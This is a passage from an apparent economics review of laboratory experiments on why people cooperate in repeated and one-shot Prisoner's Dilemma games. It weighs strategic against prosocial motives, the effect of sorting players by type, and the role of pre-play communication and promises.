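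Suppose a first mover is willing to cooperate with anyone who cooperates in return, even in the last round. Only 21 per cent of second movers would return her cooperation in that round, so she would usually be the only one cooperating. She would earn 12.5 points on average by cooperating and about 16 by defecting. If she forecasts this correctly, she may defect in the last round but cooperate in earlier rounds, when about half of second movers would cooperate in return. A selfish first mover who wants to keep a profitable relationship going would make the same choices.

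The same limit applies to a first-round choice in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players move at once. Neither has seen the other act, so each is in the first mover's position. The 57 per cent figure describes people responding to a known cooperative act, so we cannot assume that the same share of opening moves is strategic.

Reuben and Suetens found that in the first round, before participants had any experience of their partner, they chose to cooperate significantly more often if the game would continue than if it would end. Their partner, their motives and the payoffs for that round were the same in both cases, so the future mattered from the start. We don't know how many participants were thinking about their own future earnings and how many expected their partner to do so.

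### A game where selfish players can cooperate

When a game is likely enough to continue, two selfish players can sustain cooperation without believing that anyone is prosocial. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) studied such a case in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, with 132 students at New York University. Their experiment raises the same question of why people give something up for a partner, although the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

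In each round, the computer proposed a payoff for each player, anywhere from a loss of 100 to a gain of 100. The two payoffs added up to between 0 and 100. Both players saw the proposal, and each could accept or veto it. If either vetoed it, both got nothing. Sometimes one player would lose money while the other gained more, so the player who would lose did the other a favour by accepting. Each game lasted at least six rounds, and after that there was a 0.8 chance of another round each time. Under these rules, selfish players can sustain an arrangement in which each accepts losses of up to 27, because a player who refuses to do such a favour can expect no more favours.

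Some participants met a new partner for each of ten games, and others kept one partner throughout. In half the sessions, the computer announced the last round of a game just before it began. The table shows how often people accepted a loss.

| Partner | Last round announced | Losses accepted in the last round | Losses accepted in earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for each game | Yes | 11.2% | 19.4% |
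| New for each game | No | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Same throughout | Yes | 24.1% | 22.5% |
| Same throughout | No | 23.9% | 19.7% |

Favours became rarer only when players knew that they would not meet the partner again. Players who kept the same partner usually played another game together after the announced end of one, and acceptance did not fall among them. This supports the view that acceptance fell among players with changing partners because they had no future with the partner, rather than because they heard that the game was about to end.

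The comparison also shows a good deal of cooperation that does not look strategic. Among people with changing partners who knew when the game would end, acceptance in the last round was still more than half its earlier level. People may have done some of these favours out of kindness, at a small loss to themselves, and others by mistake.

Cabral and colleagues nevertheless classed 74.2 per cent of participants as strictly selfish. They analysed each person's decisions statistically and counted someone as selfish if the size of their own payoff predicted acceptance and the size of the partner's payoff did not. A selfish player in a lasting relationship should decide this way, accepting any loss below some limit. About a fifth of participants also responded to what the partner stood to gain. But people may care about their partner's payoff even if the analysis detects no response to it, and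 someone who accepts small losses out of a sense of duty would also be classed as selfish.

A partner's past kindness rarely helped predict whether a person would accept a particular proposal, but it may have mattered more over a longer period. Among people who kept the same partner, those whose partner had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. In the version published in 2014, Cabral and colleagues still attribute most favours to selfish, forward-looking behaviour, but also report "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior".

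### What the fall in the last round can show

In games of known length, cooperation often holds up for many rounds and then drops sharply. In the ten-round games run by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, it stayed at about 40 to 60 per cent until the final round and then collapsed. The size of the drop does not necessarily show how much of the earlier cooperation was strategic.

The drop shows that some people's cooperation depended on there being future rounds, or that they thought other people's did. A conditional cooperator who expects her partner to defect in the last round will defect too. One selfish player can therefore cause two defections, and if people overestimate how selfish others are, the drop could occur with hardly any selfish players.

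The two-round games show how uncertain the motives for first-round cooperation can be. Andreoni and Samuelson recorded 232 games in which both players cooperated in round one, excluding games in which one of the rounds was worth nothing. In round two, 72 per cent of these players defected, although each had just seen the partner cooperate. Some had presumably cooperated to set up a profitable defection, and others may have suspected that the partner had done so. Because both players moved at once, we cannot tell these two groups apart by their choices.

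Cooperation can also fall because people react to a defection they have already seen. In the earlier example from Andreoni and Samuelson's model, half of the players cooperate in a one-shot game and a quarter always prefer to defect. If the same people play twice, with two-thirds of the stakes in round two, everyone except that quarter cooperates in round one. The model predicts that cooperation then falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent in round two, because conditional cooperators who met a defector stop cooperating. First-round cooperation is therefore 25 points above the one-shot rate and 12.5 points above the last-round rate, even though the people who always prefer to defect never cooperate.

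Their data suggest that committed defectors start to cooperate in round one when enough of the stakes are in round two. Mutual cooperation followed by mutual defection was rare when round one carried most of the stakes, and became common as more of the stakes moved to round two. The model predicts this pattern because a committed defector benefits from cooperating first only when the round-two stakes are large enough.

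Cooperation was 32.9 percentage points lower in the last round than in earlier ones. Reuben and Suetens could divide this drop into its causes because they knew what each second mover would have done in every case.

| Cause of the drop | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| First movers expected second movers to defect | 18.6 |
| Second movers had been cooperating strategically | 13.6 |
| Second movers reacted to more defections by first movers | 0.8 |

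More than half of the drop came from first movers, who probably defected because they expected no cooperation in return. They could hardly have hoped to exploit anyone, since second movers almost never cooperated with a defector. Their expectation was largely correct, since most second movers who had been returning cooperation stopped doing so. This is evidence about the second movers' motives, but the first movers could have been either selfish or conditionally cooperative.

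Cooperation in the last round is easier to interpret because it cannot be an attempt to influence the partner in later rounds of that game. Allowing for mistakes, its rate gives a minimum for the share of people with prosocial motives. In the same experiment, 15 per cent of all last-round choices were cooperative, but in 21 per cent of cases second movers chose to return cooperation if the first mover offered it. The lower figure misses people who were willing to cooperate but whose partner defected.

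With practice, players of finitely repeated games often start to defect before the last round, which makes the late drop in cooperation harder to use as a measure of strategic cooperation. Selten and Stoecker (1986) thought that each player learns to defect slightly earlier than the partner is likely to. Embrey and colleagues point out that this account rests partly on inferences about what players expected. Once defection spreads over several rounds, a player who defects in round eight could be carrying out a selfish plan, anticipating the partner's, or retaliating for a defection in round seven.

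## Do more altruistic people open with cooperation more often?

If first-round choices measured prosocial motives, people who show such motives in another task should cooperate more often in the first round. Whether they do depends on the other task. When cooperation is profitable, people who give money in a dictator game seem to cooperate in the first round about as often as people who keep everything. People who return a partner's cooperation in a one-shot game cooperate in the first round far more often than people who don't, but the experiment that found this also grouped them with similar people.

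### Giving money away

Dreber and colleagues compared giving and cooperation in an experiment with 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area. Participants first played about 11 indefinitely repeated games, each with a new partner. The continuation probability δ was 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount, depending on the session. Thirty units were worth a dollar.

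The computer also switched a player's choice to the opposite one time in eight, and the partner saw only the result. A defection could be an accident, as it can be outside the laboratory. These errors make cooperation harder to sustain. Without them, δ* would equal the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.67 at the lowest ratio, well below 7/8, but with them, always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio. At the other three ratios, selfish players can still have good reason to open with cooperation.

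After the repeated games, participants played a dictator game, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part later. About 45 per cent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Dreber and colleagues compared this choice with behaviour in the last four repeated games, when participants had some experience. The table covers 240 people because the earliest sessions had no dictator game.

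| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit at least twice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is cooperation an equilibrium for selfish players? | No | Yes |
| First-round cooperation | 54% | 75–79% |
| Did givers cooperate more over all rounds? | Yes, by roughly 16 points | No significant difference |
| Did givers cooperate more in first rounds? | Only after adjusting for personal characteristics | No significant difference |

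The personal characteristics were sex, age, attitude to risk and whether the person studied economics. Sex may explain why the adjustment mattered. Women gave slightly more often than men in the dictator game but opened with cooperation less often, so a simple comparison of givers and non-givers could miss a link between giving and cooperating. But the adjustment also shrank an already small group, because at least 13 of the 72 people who faced the lowest ratio and played the dictator game had not answered all the personal questions.

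The evidence that there is no link at the higher ratios is also weak. The estimated effect of giving on first-round cooperation was almost exactly zero there, but its standard error was 0.42, so an effect as large as the 0.55 estimated at the lowest ratio would usually have gone undetected. Without the adjustment, the effect of giving did not differ significantly between the lowest ratio and the others. The experiment therefore provides some evidence, but not firm evidence, that altruism matters more when cooperation isn't profitable.

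The strategies people used show a similar pattern. At the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio, people who gave nothing were more likely to defect in every round. At the higher ratios, they were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so. Differences in expected earnings could explain this reversal. When the benefit was four times the cost, always defecting against the other participants would earn about 21 units a game on average, compared with about 29 for tit-for-tat. At the lowest ratio, always defecting would earn 3.7 units, compared with 2.4 for tit-for-tat.

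### What players said about their motives

Dreber and colleagues also asked participants why they had cooperated. At least three-quarters rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other person. People who put more weight on long-run earnings opened with cooperation more often at every ratio, while a wish to help did not predict cooperation. Participants answered after the games, so some may have been rationalising their choices.

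At the lowest ratio, always defecting paid better than cooperating, yet 54 per cent of first-round choices were cooperative. Some of these players may have cooperated to earn more, mistakenly reasoning as if there were no errors, in which case cooperation would have been sustainable. Researchers therefore can't treat every unprofitable act of cooperation as a sign of altruism.

Participants also answered a questionnaire about how often they did kind things, such as helping a colleague who had made a mistake or donating to relieve suffering abroad. Those who reported doing so more often tended to give more in the dictator game, but they opened with cooperation less often at the lowest ratio.

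Dislike of inequality could produce a similar pattern. Dreber and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a player who loses two units of satisfaction for every unit she is behind her partner and 0.6 for every unit she is ahead. She should always defect at the lowest ratio. At higher ratios, her best strategy, by a narrow margin, is to defect first and then copy her partner, because this protects her from being exploited at the start. Few people played this way at the higher ratios, and their estimated share never exceeded 5 per cent.

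### Other evidence that altruism matters little

In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) call the overall evidence mixed. They cite one other experiment that compared donations with indefinitely repeated play, by Davis, Ivanov and Korenok (2016). In that experiment, 87 students played repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.93 and returned a week later for other tasks, including choosing how much of $20 to donate to a children's charity. Students who donated more were not consistently more likely to open with cooperation. They were also less likely to switch to cooperation after defecting against a cooperative partner, the opposite of what Davis and colleagues had expected.

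Their students also played a trust game, in which one player can pass money to another, who then decides whether to return some of it. Neither passing money nor returning it consistently predicted the opening move. However, Davis and colleagues counted a link only if it appeared in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a separate pricing game, so they could have dismissed a real link that existed in only one of those games.

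In the 2018 version of their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that altruistic and trusting tendencies "do not seem to play an important role in indefinitely repeated games". But Ghidoni and Suetens, for example, found that people who scored higher on measures of prosociality cooperated more in first rounds.

### Sorting people by how they return cooperation

Kölle and colleagues argue that comparing individuals this way can miss the effect of social preferences. Selfish players may cooperate strategically, and conditional cooperators may defect because they expect selfish partners, which makes the two types look more alike. To avoid this problem, the researchers changed who played with whom.

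In Kölle and colleagues' experiments, 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn first played a one-shot sequential game using the strategy method. The payoffs were T = €25, R = €15, P = €10 and S = €0, the same as in Dreber and colleagues' lowest ratio but on a different scale. The researchers classed the 44 per cent of participants who would return a partner's cooperation as prosocial and the rest as selfish.

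The "selfish" category here includes some people who care about their partner. Returning cooperation means giving up €10 to spare the partner a loss of €15. By the formula from Fehr and Charness, a person does this only if the weight β on the partner's payoff is at least 0.4, so someone with a β of 0.3 would be classed as selfish.

Participants then joined groups of about ten that were all prosocial, all selfish, or mixed, and played 20 indefinitely repeated games with changing partners from their group. In the main experiment, Kölle and colleagues told participants their group's type and set δ at 0.6, just below the δ* of 0.67. In one further experiment the researchers did not tell participants about the groups, and in another they raised δ to 0.8, high enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation. The table shows average first-round cooperation.

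| Condition | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, group type announced | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| δ = 0.6, group type not announced | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| δ = 0.8, group type announced | 85% | 67% | 40% |

Prosocial groups opened with cooperation more often than selfish groups from the first game, and the difference lasted. In the main experiment, prosocial groups opened with cooperation 81 per cent of the time in their first game and 66 per cent in the last ten. Selfish groups fell from 27 to 11 per cent. When other participants played 40 games instead of 20, the rates over the last 20 games were 61 per cent for prosocial groups and 22 per cent for selfish groups.

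At δ = 0.6, optimism alone gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. Suppose she is certain that her partner will use grim trigger. Kölle and colleagues paid for the last round of a randomly chosen game, so always cooperating would earn her €15. Always defecting would earn her €25 if the game ended after one round, a 40 per cent chance, and €10 otherwise, for an average of €16. She would therefore do better by defecting, but only by €1 on average.

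The result at δ = 0.8 challenges Dal Bó and Fréchette's conclusion more directly, because selfish players could have sustained cooperation there too. They cooperated more than at δ = 0.6, but still less than half as often as the prosocial groups.

### How both sets of results can hold

Kartal and Müller offer a model that can explain much of the disagreement. Each player has a taste for cooperation, which the partner can't see. She chooses between always defecting and a conditional strategy, such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger, that opens with cooperation. Her choice depends on how strong her taste is and how many others she expects to cooperate. In equilibrium, players open with cooperation if their taste for it is above a cutoff and always defect if it is below. Their expectations match the share of people above the cutoff.

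The cutoff depends on the game and the population. A higher δ makes successful cooperation last longer, so people with weaker prosocial motives also open with cooperation. Adding people with strong prosocial motives makes cooperation less risky, which can lead others to cooperate.

In a simplified example with the payoffs from Kölle and colleagues, five members of a group of ten are purely selfish. The other five are prosocial and get satisfaction worth €10 from any round in which both players cooperate, just enough to make them return cooperation in a one-shot game. All ten know this, and the prosocial members expect each other to open with cooperation.

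Tom is one of the selfish members, and five of his nine possible partners are prosocial. If δ is 0.6 and he expects the other selfish members to defect, he can earn an average of €11.00 with grim trigger and €13.33 by always defecting, so he defects. The prosocial members still do better by cooperating, because each needs only about a 31 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator and has about a 44 per cent chance (four of nine possible partners). The first-round cooperation rate is therefore 50 per cent, with all the prosocial members cooperating and all the selfish members defecting.

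If δ rises to 0.8, Tom earns more with grim trigger (€11.89) than by always defecting (€11.67), even if every other selfish member defects. He and the other selfish members therefore open with cooperation. The rate rises to 100 per cent, so a researcher who compared motives with opening moves would find no link.

In a group of ten people like Tom, with δ still at 0.8, each should cooperate only if he thinks at least half of the others will. They could all cooperate or all defect, depending on what they expect. In a group of ten prosocial people, each would cooperate if she expected at least one in seven of the others to. Sorting people into groups by motive can therefore produce large differences in cooperation between the groups, even when motives make no difference within a mixed group.

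As in the example, cooperation in the actual mixed groups rose with δ, from 35 per cent at δ = 0.6 to 67 per cent at δ = 0.8. At the lower δ, it was below the average of the prosocial and selfish groups (45 per cent). At the higher δ, it was slightly above their average (62.5 per cent). This is what we would expect if selfish partners discourage prosocial players when δ is low, and prosocial partners encourage selfish players when it is high.

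The model does not fully explain what Dreber and colleagues found. About a quarter of first-round choices at their higher ratios were still defections. If everyone had the same expectations, the defectors should have been the people with the weakest taste for cooperation, and dictator giving should have predicted who they were if it measured that taste well. Dreber and colleagues suggest that many of them had not learned that cooperating would earn them more. A player who expects everyone to defect will defect too, and the random errors make it hard for her to discover that she is wrong. Differences in beliefs could then affect first-round choices much more than differences in motives do.

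Kartal and Müller's own experiment, run in Vienna, shows how strategic risk can hide a willingness to cooperate. It used Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 game with R = 32 and δ = 0.5, in which selfish players cannot sustain cooperation. Players cooperated in 17 per cent of first-round choices when both moved at once. When they took turns, 31 per cent of first movers cooperated, and second movers returned cooperation 62 per cent of the time.

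That last figure probably overstates the share of people willing to return cooperation. First movers are likely to cooperate more in groups where others return cooperation, so those groups supply more of the observations. With the same payoffs and δ, Ghidoni and Suetens found that only a third of second movers returned cooperation more than half the time. That is still about twice the share of cooperative opening moves in Kartal and Müller's simultaneous game.

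### Does the dictator game measure the wrong motive?

Kölle and colleagues argue that the dictator game "fails to capture the nature of social preferences at play in strategic settings". The recipient in a dictator game has done nothing that the giver could reward, so someone who likes to return cooperation but feels no duty to support strangers may keep all the money. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, 40 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators and only 4 per cent cooperated whatever their partner did. If dictator giving mainly reflects unconditional generosity, it measures a motive that few people seem to act on in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

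The cost of helping also differs between the games. In a dictator game, giving the other person a dollar costs a dollar. By the formula from Fehr and Charness, a person should do this only if β is above 0.5. In Dreber and colleagues' games, cooperating with a partner who is certain to cooperate requires a β of at least 0.4 at the lowest ratio and only 0.2 at the highest. A person with a β of 0.3 would therefore count as selfish in the dictator game, even though she would cooperate with such a partner in a one-shot game at the highest ratio. The average β in the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, 0.337, is also between 0.2 and 0.5. As the ratio rises, the dictator game would classify a larger number of prosocial people as selfish. This would weaken any link between giving and cooperation at high ratios, where Dreber and colleagues found none.

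Giving in the dictator game is still some evidence of generosity. Dreber and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people who gave more also donated more to charity, were more likely to return money they received in misaddressed envelopes, and helped more in an unrelated task. One study also linked giving to second movers' behaviour in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a measure close to the one Kölle and colleagues used. But giving also depends on details such as whether the experimenter can identify the giver and what other options are available. A single decision about $6 is therefore a rough measure of generosity, which tends to make real links with other behaviour look weaker.

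The dictator game came last, so earlier play could also have affected giving. Average gifts did not differ significantly between the four ratios, so a more cooperative game did not make people noticeably more generous. At the higher ratios, people who had earned more gave more, but adjusting for earnings did not change the main results.

A better measure than the dictator game may not resolve the disagreement between studies. In the trust game that Davis and colleagues used, the second player decides whether to reward a partner's trust, much as a second mover decides whether to return cooperation. That choice did not consistently predict the opening move either. The dictator game's faults can therefore explain only part of the difference between the earlier studies and the results of Kölle and colleagues. The rest may come from the earlier studies' small samples or from the sorting itself.

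### Does sorting change motives or beliefs?

Telling people that everyone in their group returned cooperation in an earlier game gives them a reason to expect cooperation again. It may also make them feel part of a cooperative group, while members of a selfish group may feel freer to defect. The groups in the main experiment therefore differed in more than their members' preferences.

The experiment without announcements removes most of this problem. The gap between prosocial and selfish groups was 46 percentage points, compared with 54 in the main experiment, and neither type of group behaved significantly differently across the two experiments. The gap also appeared in the first repeated game, before participants could learn anything about their group from experience, so the people who had chosen to return cooperation in the one-shot game must already have differed from the others in their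 own motives, beliefs or habits.

Even without an announcement, participants sorted by their second-mover choices may have differed in how much cooperation they expected from others. People who would return cooperation themselves may assume that others would too, and so feel safer opening with it. Sorting participants this way can't separate optimism from prosocial motives in the repeated game.

Beliefs also change with experience. First-round cooperation in the announced mixed groups fell from 47 per cent in the first game to an average of 29 per cent in the last ten games. Prosocial members who met defectors may have become more cautious, while the same people in a prosocial group would have met more cooperators and had less reason to change. By the later games, differences in opening moves reflect the partners people have met as well as their initial motives.

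Another concern is that the sorting task and the repeated game had identical payoffs and were played in one session, so anyone who tended to pick the cooperative option out of habit or confusion might have done so in both. Confusion seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because everyone had to answer questions about the rules correctly before starting, and prosocial and selfish participants did equally well on a reasoning test.

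Participants in the announced experiments knew that their choices in the sorting task would affect the next part, so they might also have chosen strategically. A selfish person could have pretended to be prosocial in the hope of meeting people to exploit. That would have put selfish players into the prosocial groups and probably narrowed the gap. But the share who returned cooperation was almost the same with this information (45 per cent) as without it (43 per cent).

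The prosocial participants were not necessarily more altruistic in the everyday sense. In another task, participants divided 50 balls between two urns. The instructions gave a rule to use the blue urn, although each ball there earned half as much as one in the yellow urn. Prosocial participants put an average of 23 balls in the blue urn, while selfish participants put in 15. Following the rule benefited nobody else. Some people may return cooperation because they think it is the rule, not because they care what their partner earns. That motive would still be prosocial, since it doesn't depend on future rounds, but a dictator game might not detect it.

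Even with gaps this large, one person's opening move is an uncertain sign of whether they are prosocial. If 44 per cent of people are prosocial and each type opens as it did in its own announced groups, a player who opens with cooperation has a 76 per cent chance of being prosocial when δ is 0.6, but only 63 per cent when δ is 0.8. In an ordinary mixed population, the move could be an even weaker sign at the higher δ, because selfish players who expect to meet prosocial partners have more reason to open with cooperation.

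## What does communication reveal in a one-shot game?

Suppose Tom and Priya can talk for a few minutes before playing a one-shot game. With no later round, neither can threaten retaliation or offer future cooperation, so if people cooperate more after talking, something else must explain it. Talking may change what players believe about each other. They may make promises they don't want to break, remind each other of a norm such as fairness, or come to see each other less as strangers.

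A change in beliefs can't make Tom cooperate, because he is selfish, but it can be enough to make a conditional cooperator like Priya do so. Talking can therefore reveal a willingness to cooperate that does not show in an ordinary one-shot game. It can also create a new reason to cooperate, such as a promise, and then the choice is weak evidence of how the player would treat someone she had never spoken to.

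*The sources of the communication gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites meta-analyses by Sally and Balliet in which the chance to meet and talk raised cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points. These analyses cover social dilemmas in general, not just the two-player game.

### Four ways to meet a partner

Simin He and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Amsterdam to find out why communication increases cooperation. The payoffs were T = €12, R = €8, P = €4 and S = €0, and each participant played once, with a partner who had been waiting in another room. Every pair met face to face at some point, but the four conditions differed in when they met and what they could say.

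In the baseline, participants made their choices and then met in silence for ten seconds. In the silent condition, they had the same ten-second meeting before choosing. In another condition, they talked for two minutes before choosing but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, so they could not promise to cooperate even if they meant it. In the free-talk condition, they had two minutes and could say whatever they liked. After meeting, they went back to their separate rooms to choose.

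| Condition | Cooperation rate | Pairs in which both cooperated | Average belief that the partner would cooperate, before meeting | Same belief after meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent meeting after choosing | 21% | 4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Silent meeting before choosing | 24% | 8% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Talk without promises | 43% | 22% | 44.5% | 55.0% |
| Free talk | 77% | 68% | 51.9% | 70.2% |

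The baseline includes a meeting to control for reputation. People who know they will meet their partner may cooperate to avoid embarrassment, or because they might run into the partner on campus. Participants in the baseline and the silent condition knew they would meet their partner, so any difference between them should come from seeing the partner before choosing. Cooperation rates differed by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Bohnet and Frey (1999) had found that people cooperated more when they could see each other, but their anonymous players never met, and He and colleagues think reputation explains that result.

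Talking without promises raised cooperation by 19 points over the silent meeting, and allowing promises raised it by another 34 points. In the free-talk condition, 61 of the 74 participants made some kind of promise, and 54 of those 61 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made no promise.

### Dividing up the 56 points

Free talk raised cooperation by 56 points over the baseline. The last 34 of those points may not all be due to commitment, because a promise gives the speaker a reason to cooperate and also gives the listener a reason to expect cooperation. A conditional cooperator who hears a promise may cooperate even if she has made none herself.

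The researchers used participants' stated beliefs to separate the two effects. They pooled the three conditions without promises and calculated the share of people who cooperated at each level of belief about the partner. The share rose from zero among the most pessimistic to nearly 100 per cent among the most optimistic. They then used these rates to estimate how likely each person in the free-talk condition would have been to cooperate without promises, given the same belief. The estimates averaged 62.4 per cent.

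The actual cooperation rate was 77 per cent, 14.6 points higher than people's beliefs alone would predict. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* attributes this difference to commitment. It attributes the other 41.4 points, or 74 per cent of the increase, to type recognition, which means judging from a meeting or conversation whether the partner is likely to cooperate. The later published version, which has the same title, also concludes that type recognition accounts for the largest part of the increase.

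Type recognition can raise cooperation even if people become no more optimistic on average. Suppose half of all partners cooperate, and Priya cooperates only if she thinks her partner is at least 60 per cent likely to cooperate. If she can't tell partners apart, she puts the chance at 50 per cent each time and always defects. If a conversation lets her tell them apart perfectly, she cooperates with half of them. Her average estimate is 50 per cent in both cases. The same information would make her cooperate less if she needed only a 40 per cent chance, because she would otherwise have cooperated with everyone.

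### How firm is the split?

The 74 per cent includes every change in belief, whatever caused it. Suppose Priya thinks Tom is selfish but keeps his word. If he promises to cooperate, she becomes more optimistic only because she thinks the promise commits him, but the calculation counts her response as type recognition. The 26 per cent credited to commitment therefore covers the direct effect of a person's own promise, but not the effect of promises on the people who hear them. When He and colleagues banned promises, cooperation rose to only 43 per cent. That was a rise of 22 percentage points, or 39 per cent of the 56-point increase found when promises were allowed. The remaining 61 per cent appeared only when people could make promises.

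Some of the change in beliefs also came before the partners had met. Participants who knew they would be able to talk freely initially put the chance of their partner cooperating at 52 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent in the baseline. By the time they chose, the free-talk group's average was 70 per cent. Nearly half of the 33-point difference from the baseline therefore existed before they had seen or heard their partner, when they were predicting how conversation would affect people in general rather than recognising their partner's type.

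The calculation also assumes that beliefs cause choices. Participants who met before choosing stated the relevant beliefs after they had chosen, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Someone who had defected might have justified her choice by saying that her partner would probably defect too. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) found that 87 per cent of players' guesses about a partner matched what the player had just done to that partner, yet the guesses were no more accurate than chance. If something similar happened in Amsterdam, people who cooperated only to keep a promise would have reported optimistic beliefs afterwards, and the calculation would have attributed part of their cooperation to type recognition.

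He and his colleagues reply that people's beliefs after a conversation did help predict what their partner would do, which could not happen if people had only been projecting their own choices. This shows that the beliefs contained some information about the partner, but not how much they influenced behaviour.

The increase in cooperation from silence to talk without promises is also less certain than it looks. He and colleagues excluded pairs who broke the rules, including 13 who made forbidden promises and eight who signalled to each other in the silent condition, for example by making an X with their hands (X was the label for cooperation). These people were probably keener than average to cooperate. With everyone included, the cooperation rates in the four conditions were 21, 33, 40 and 79 per cent, so talk without promises raised cooperation by only 7 points over silence instead of 19.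 Much of that difference comes from the early silent sessions, which took place before the instructions explicitly ruled out gestures. Without those sessions, the silent rate was 25 per cent.

Finally, participants could become acquainted during the two minutes of conversation, and the baseline of ten seconds of silence controls only for being seen. Participants learned at the end what their partner had chosen, and two students who had discussed their courses or mutual friends might have expected to meet again. Some of the increase may therefore come from a fear of consequences outside the game.

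### When selfish people cooperate too

After the game, He and colleagues measured prosocial motives separately. Each participant made 24 choices between two options, each of which paid one amount to the participant and another to someone else. The researchers classed participants as social if they put substantial weight on the other person's payment, and as selfish otherwise. In each condition, between 20 and 31 per cent of participants were classed as social.

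In the baseline, social people were about 41 percentage points more likely to cooperate than selfish people of the same sex, attractiveness and attitude to risk. After free talk, the gap was 14 points and marginally significant. After talk without promises, selfish people cooperated slightly more than social people, though the difference could be due to chance. Beliefs do not explain why the gap closed, because selfish and social people were equally optimistic on average in every condition.

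In the free-talk condition, 86 per cent of selfish people and 74 per cent of social people made a promise. The selfish people kept theirs 84 per cent of the time, and the social people always did. These figures imply that 17 to 20 of the 57 people who cooperated (30 to 35 per cent) were social. Social people made up 31 per cent of everyone in that condition, so cooperation after free talk is almost no help in identifying who is social.

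The same choice is much more informative in the baseline. If the 41-point gap held without the adjustments, about half of the social people and a tenth of the selfish people would have cooperated. Nearly two-thirds of the cooperators would then have been social, compared with only 27 per cent of all participants. This estimate is rough because the baseline included only about 15 social people.

An American experiment found a similar pattern among economics students. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students get to know each other in groups of three. Each student then went to a separate room and played a one-shot game with each of the other two, with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. To keep choices secret, the researchers paid each student a single sum that combined the earnings from both games with a random amount. Some groups could promise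 to cooperate, while others could talk but not make promises.

| Defection rate | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| No promises allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% |

The gap of almost 25 points between economics students and others nearly disappeared when students could make promises. The gap probably reflected more than pessimism about other people. In a separate questionnaire, 58 per cent of students in an advanced economics course said they would defect against someone who was certain to cooperate, compared with 34 per cent of students outside economics. So economics students seem less inclined to cooperate for its own sake, but about as willing as others to cooperate once they have promised to.

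This experiment also gives a reason to doubt that recognising a partner's type matters more than promises. Some of the groups who could not make promises had up to 30 minutes to talk, and others had no more than ten. Defection was about 9 points lower in the groups with more time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups who could make promises defected about 33 points less than the ten-minute groups. If most of the benefit of talking came from learning what the partner was like, the longer conversation should have helped more.

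People who keep a promise to a stranger in a one-shot game have a prosocial motive, but the conversation may have created it. Their choices therefore don't show how they would treat a partner they had not talked to.

### Optimism before a word is typed

Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, measured beliefs at more points and paid participants for accuracy. At the University of Potsdam, 144 participants each played two one-shot games with different partners. They played the first without contact and the second after a five-minute typed chat in which they could say anything that did not reveal their identity. The payoffs were T = 80, R = 50, P = 20 and S = 10 points, and nobody learned any results until the end.

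Before each choice, participants said whether they thought their partner was more likely to cooperate or defect, and rated how certain they were on a scale from a blind guess to absolutely sure. In the second game they did this before and after the chat.

| | Game without a chat | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to cooperate | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty (0 to 100) | 70 | 77 | 89 |
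| Cooperated | 44% | – | 64% |

Two-thirds of the rise in optimism came before anyone typed a message. As in Amsterdam, people seem to have expected a chat to make their partner more cooperative, whoever the partner was. The chat itself changed the minds of 28 people, 21 of whom became optimistic and 7 pessimistic.

Participants also became too optimistic. After the chat, 124 of the 144 expected cooperation, but only about 92 cooperated, so at least a quarter of those 124 were wrong. When Bruttel and Petrishcheva asked for a percentage instead, the average answer was 79 per cent, 15 points above the actual rate.

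Their main interest was in certainty. In their model, a player estimates the risk that her partner will defect and cooperates if it is below her personal limit. Her estimate is a weighted average of the risk she sees in people generally and her impression of this partner:

estimated risk = (ρ₀ × general risk + ρ × impression) / (ρ₀ + ρ),

where ρ₀ is the precision of her general belief and ρ is the precision of her impression. Suppose Priya thinks the general risk is 50 per cent, but this partner seems to carry a risk of only 20 per cent. If she trusts both equally, her estimate is 35 per cent. If her impression is three times as precise, her estimate is 27.5 per cent. With a limit of 30 per cent, she cooperates only in the second case. A more precise impression of an unreliable partner would have the opposite effect and make her more likely to defect.

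The results only partly fit this model. After the chat, optimists who were more certain cooperated more. Without a chat, certainty made no difference among optimists, though pessimists who were more certain cooperated less. Bruttel and Petrishcheva suggest that the chat made people care more about their partner's earnings. That would explain the pattern, because a selfish player defects no matter how sure she is that her partner will cooperate. If they are right, the chat changed people's motives as well as their beliefs, at least briefly.

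Everyone first played the game without a chat, so practice could have affected the comparison. Practice probably did not cause the increase in cooperation, since cooperation in one-shot games usually falls with practice.

### What do people have to talk about?

In most experiments, talking about an unrelated topic, such as films or the weather, does little to raise cooperation. It should help more if people mainly need to see and hear each other to judge whether to cooperate. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, cited by He and colleagues, 35 per cent of people cooperated after discussing an unrelated topic, compared with 27 per cent after no discussion. In *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations*, which used a three-option Prisoner's Dilemma, talking about the game raised cooperation, but talking about something else did not.

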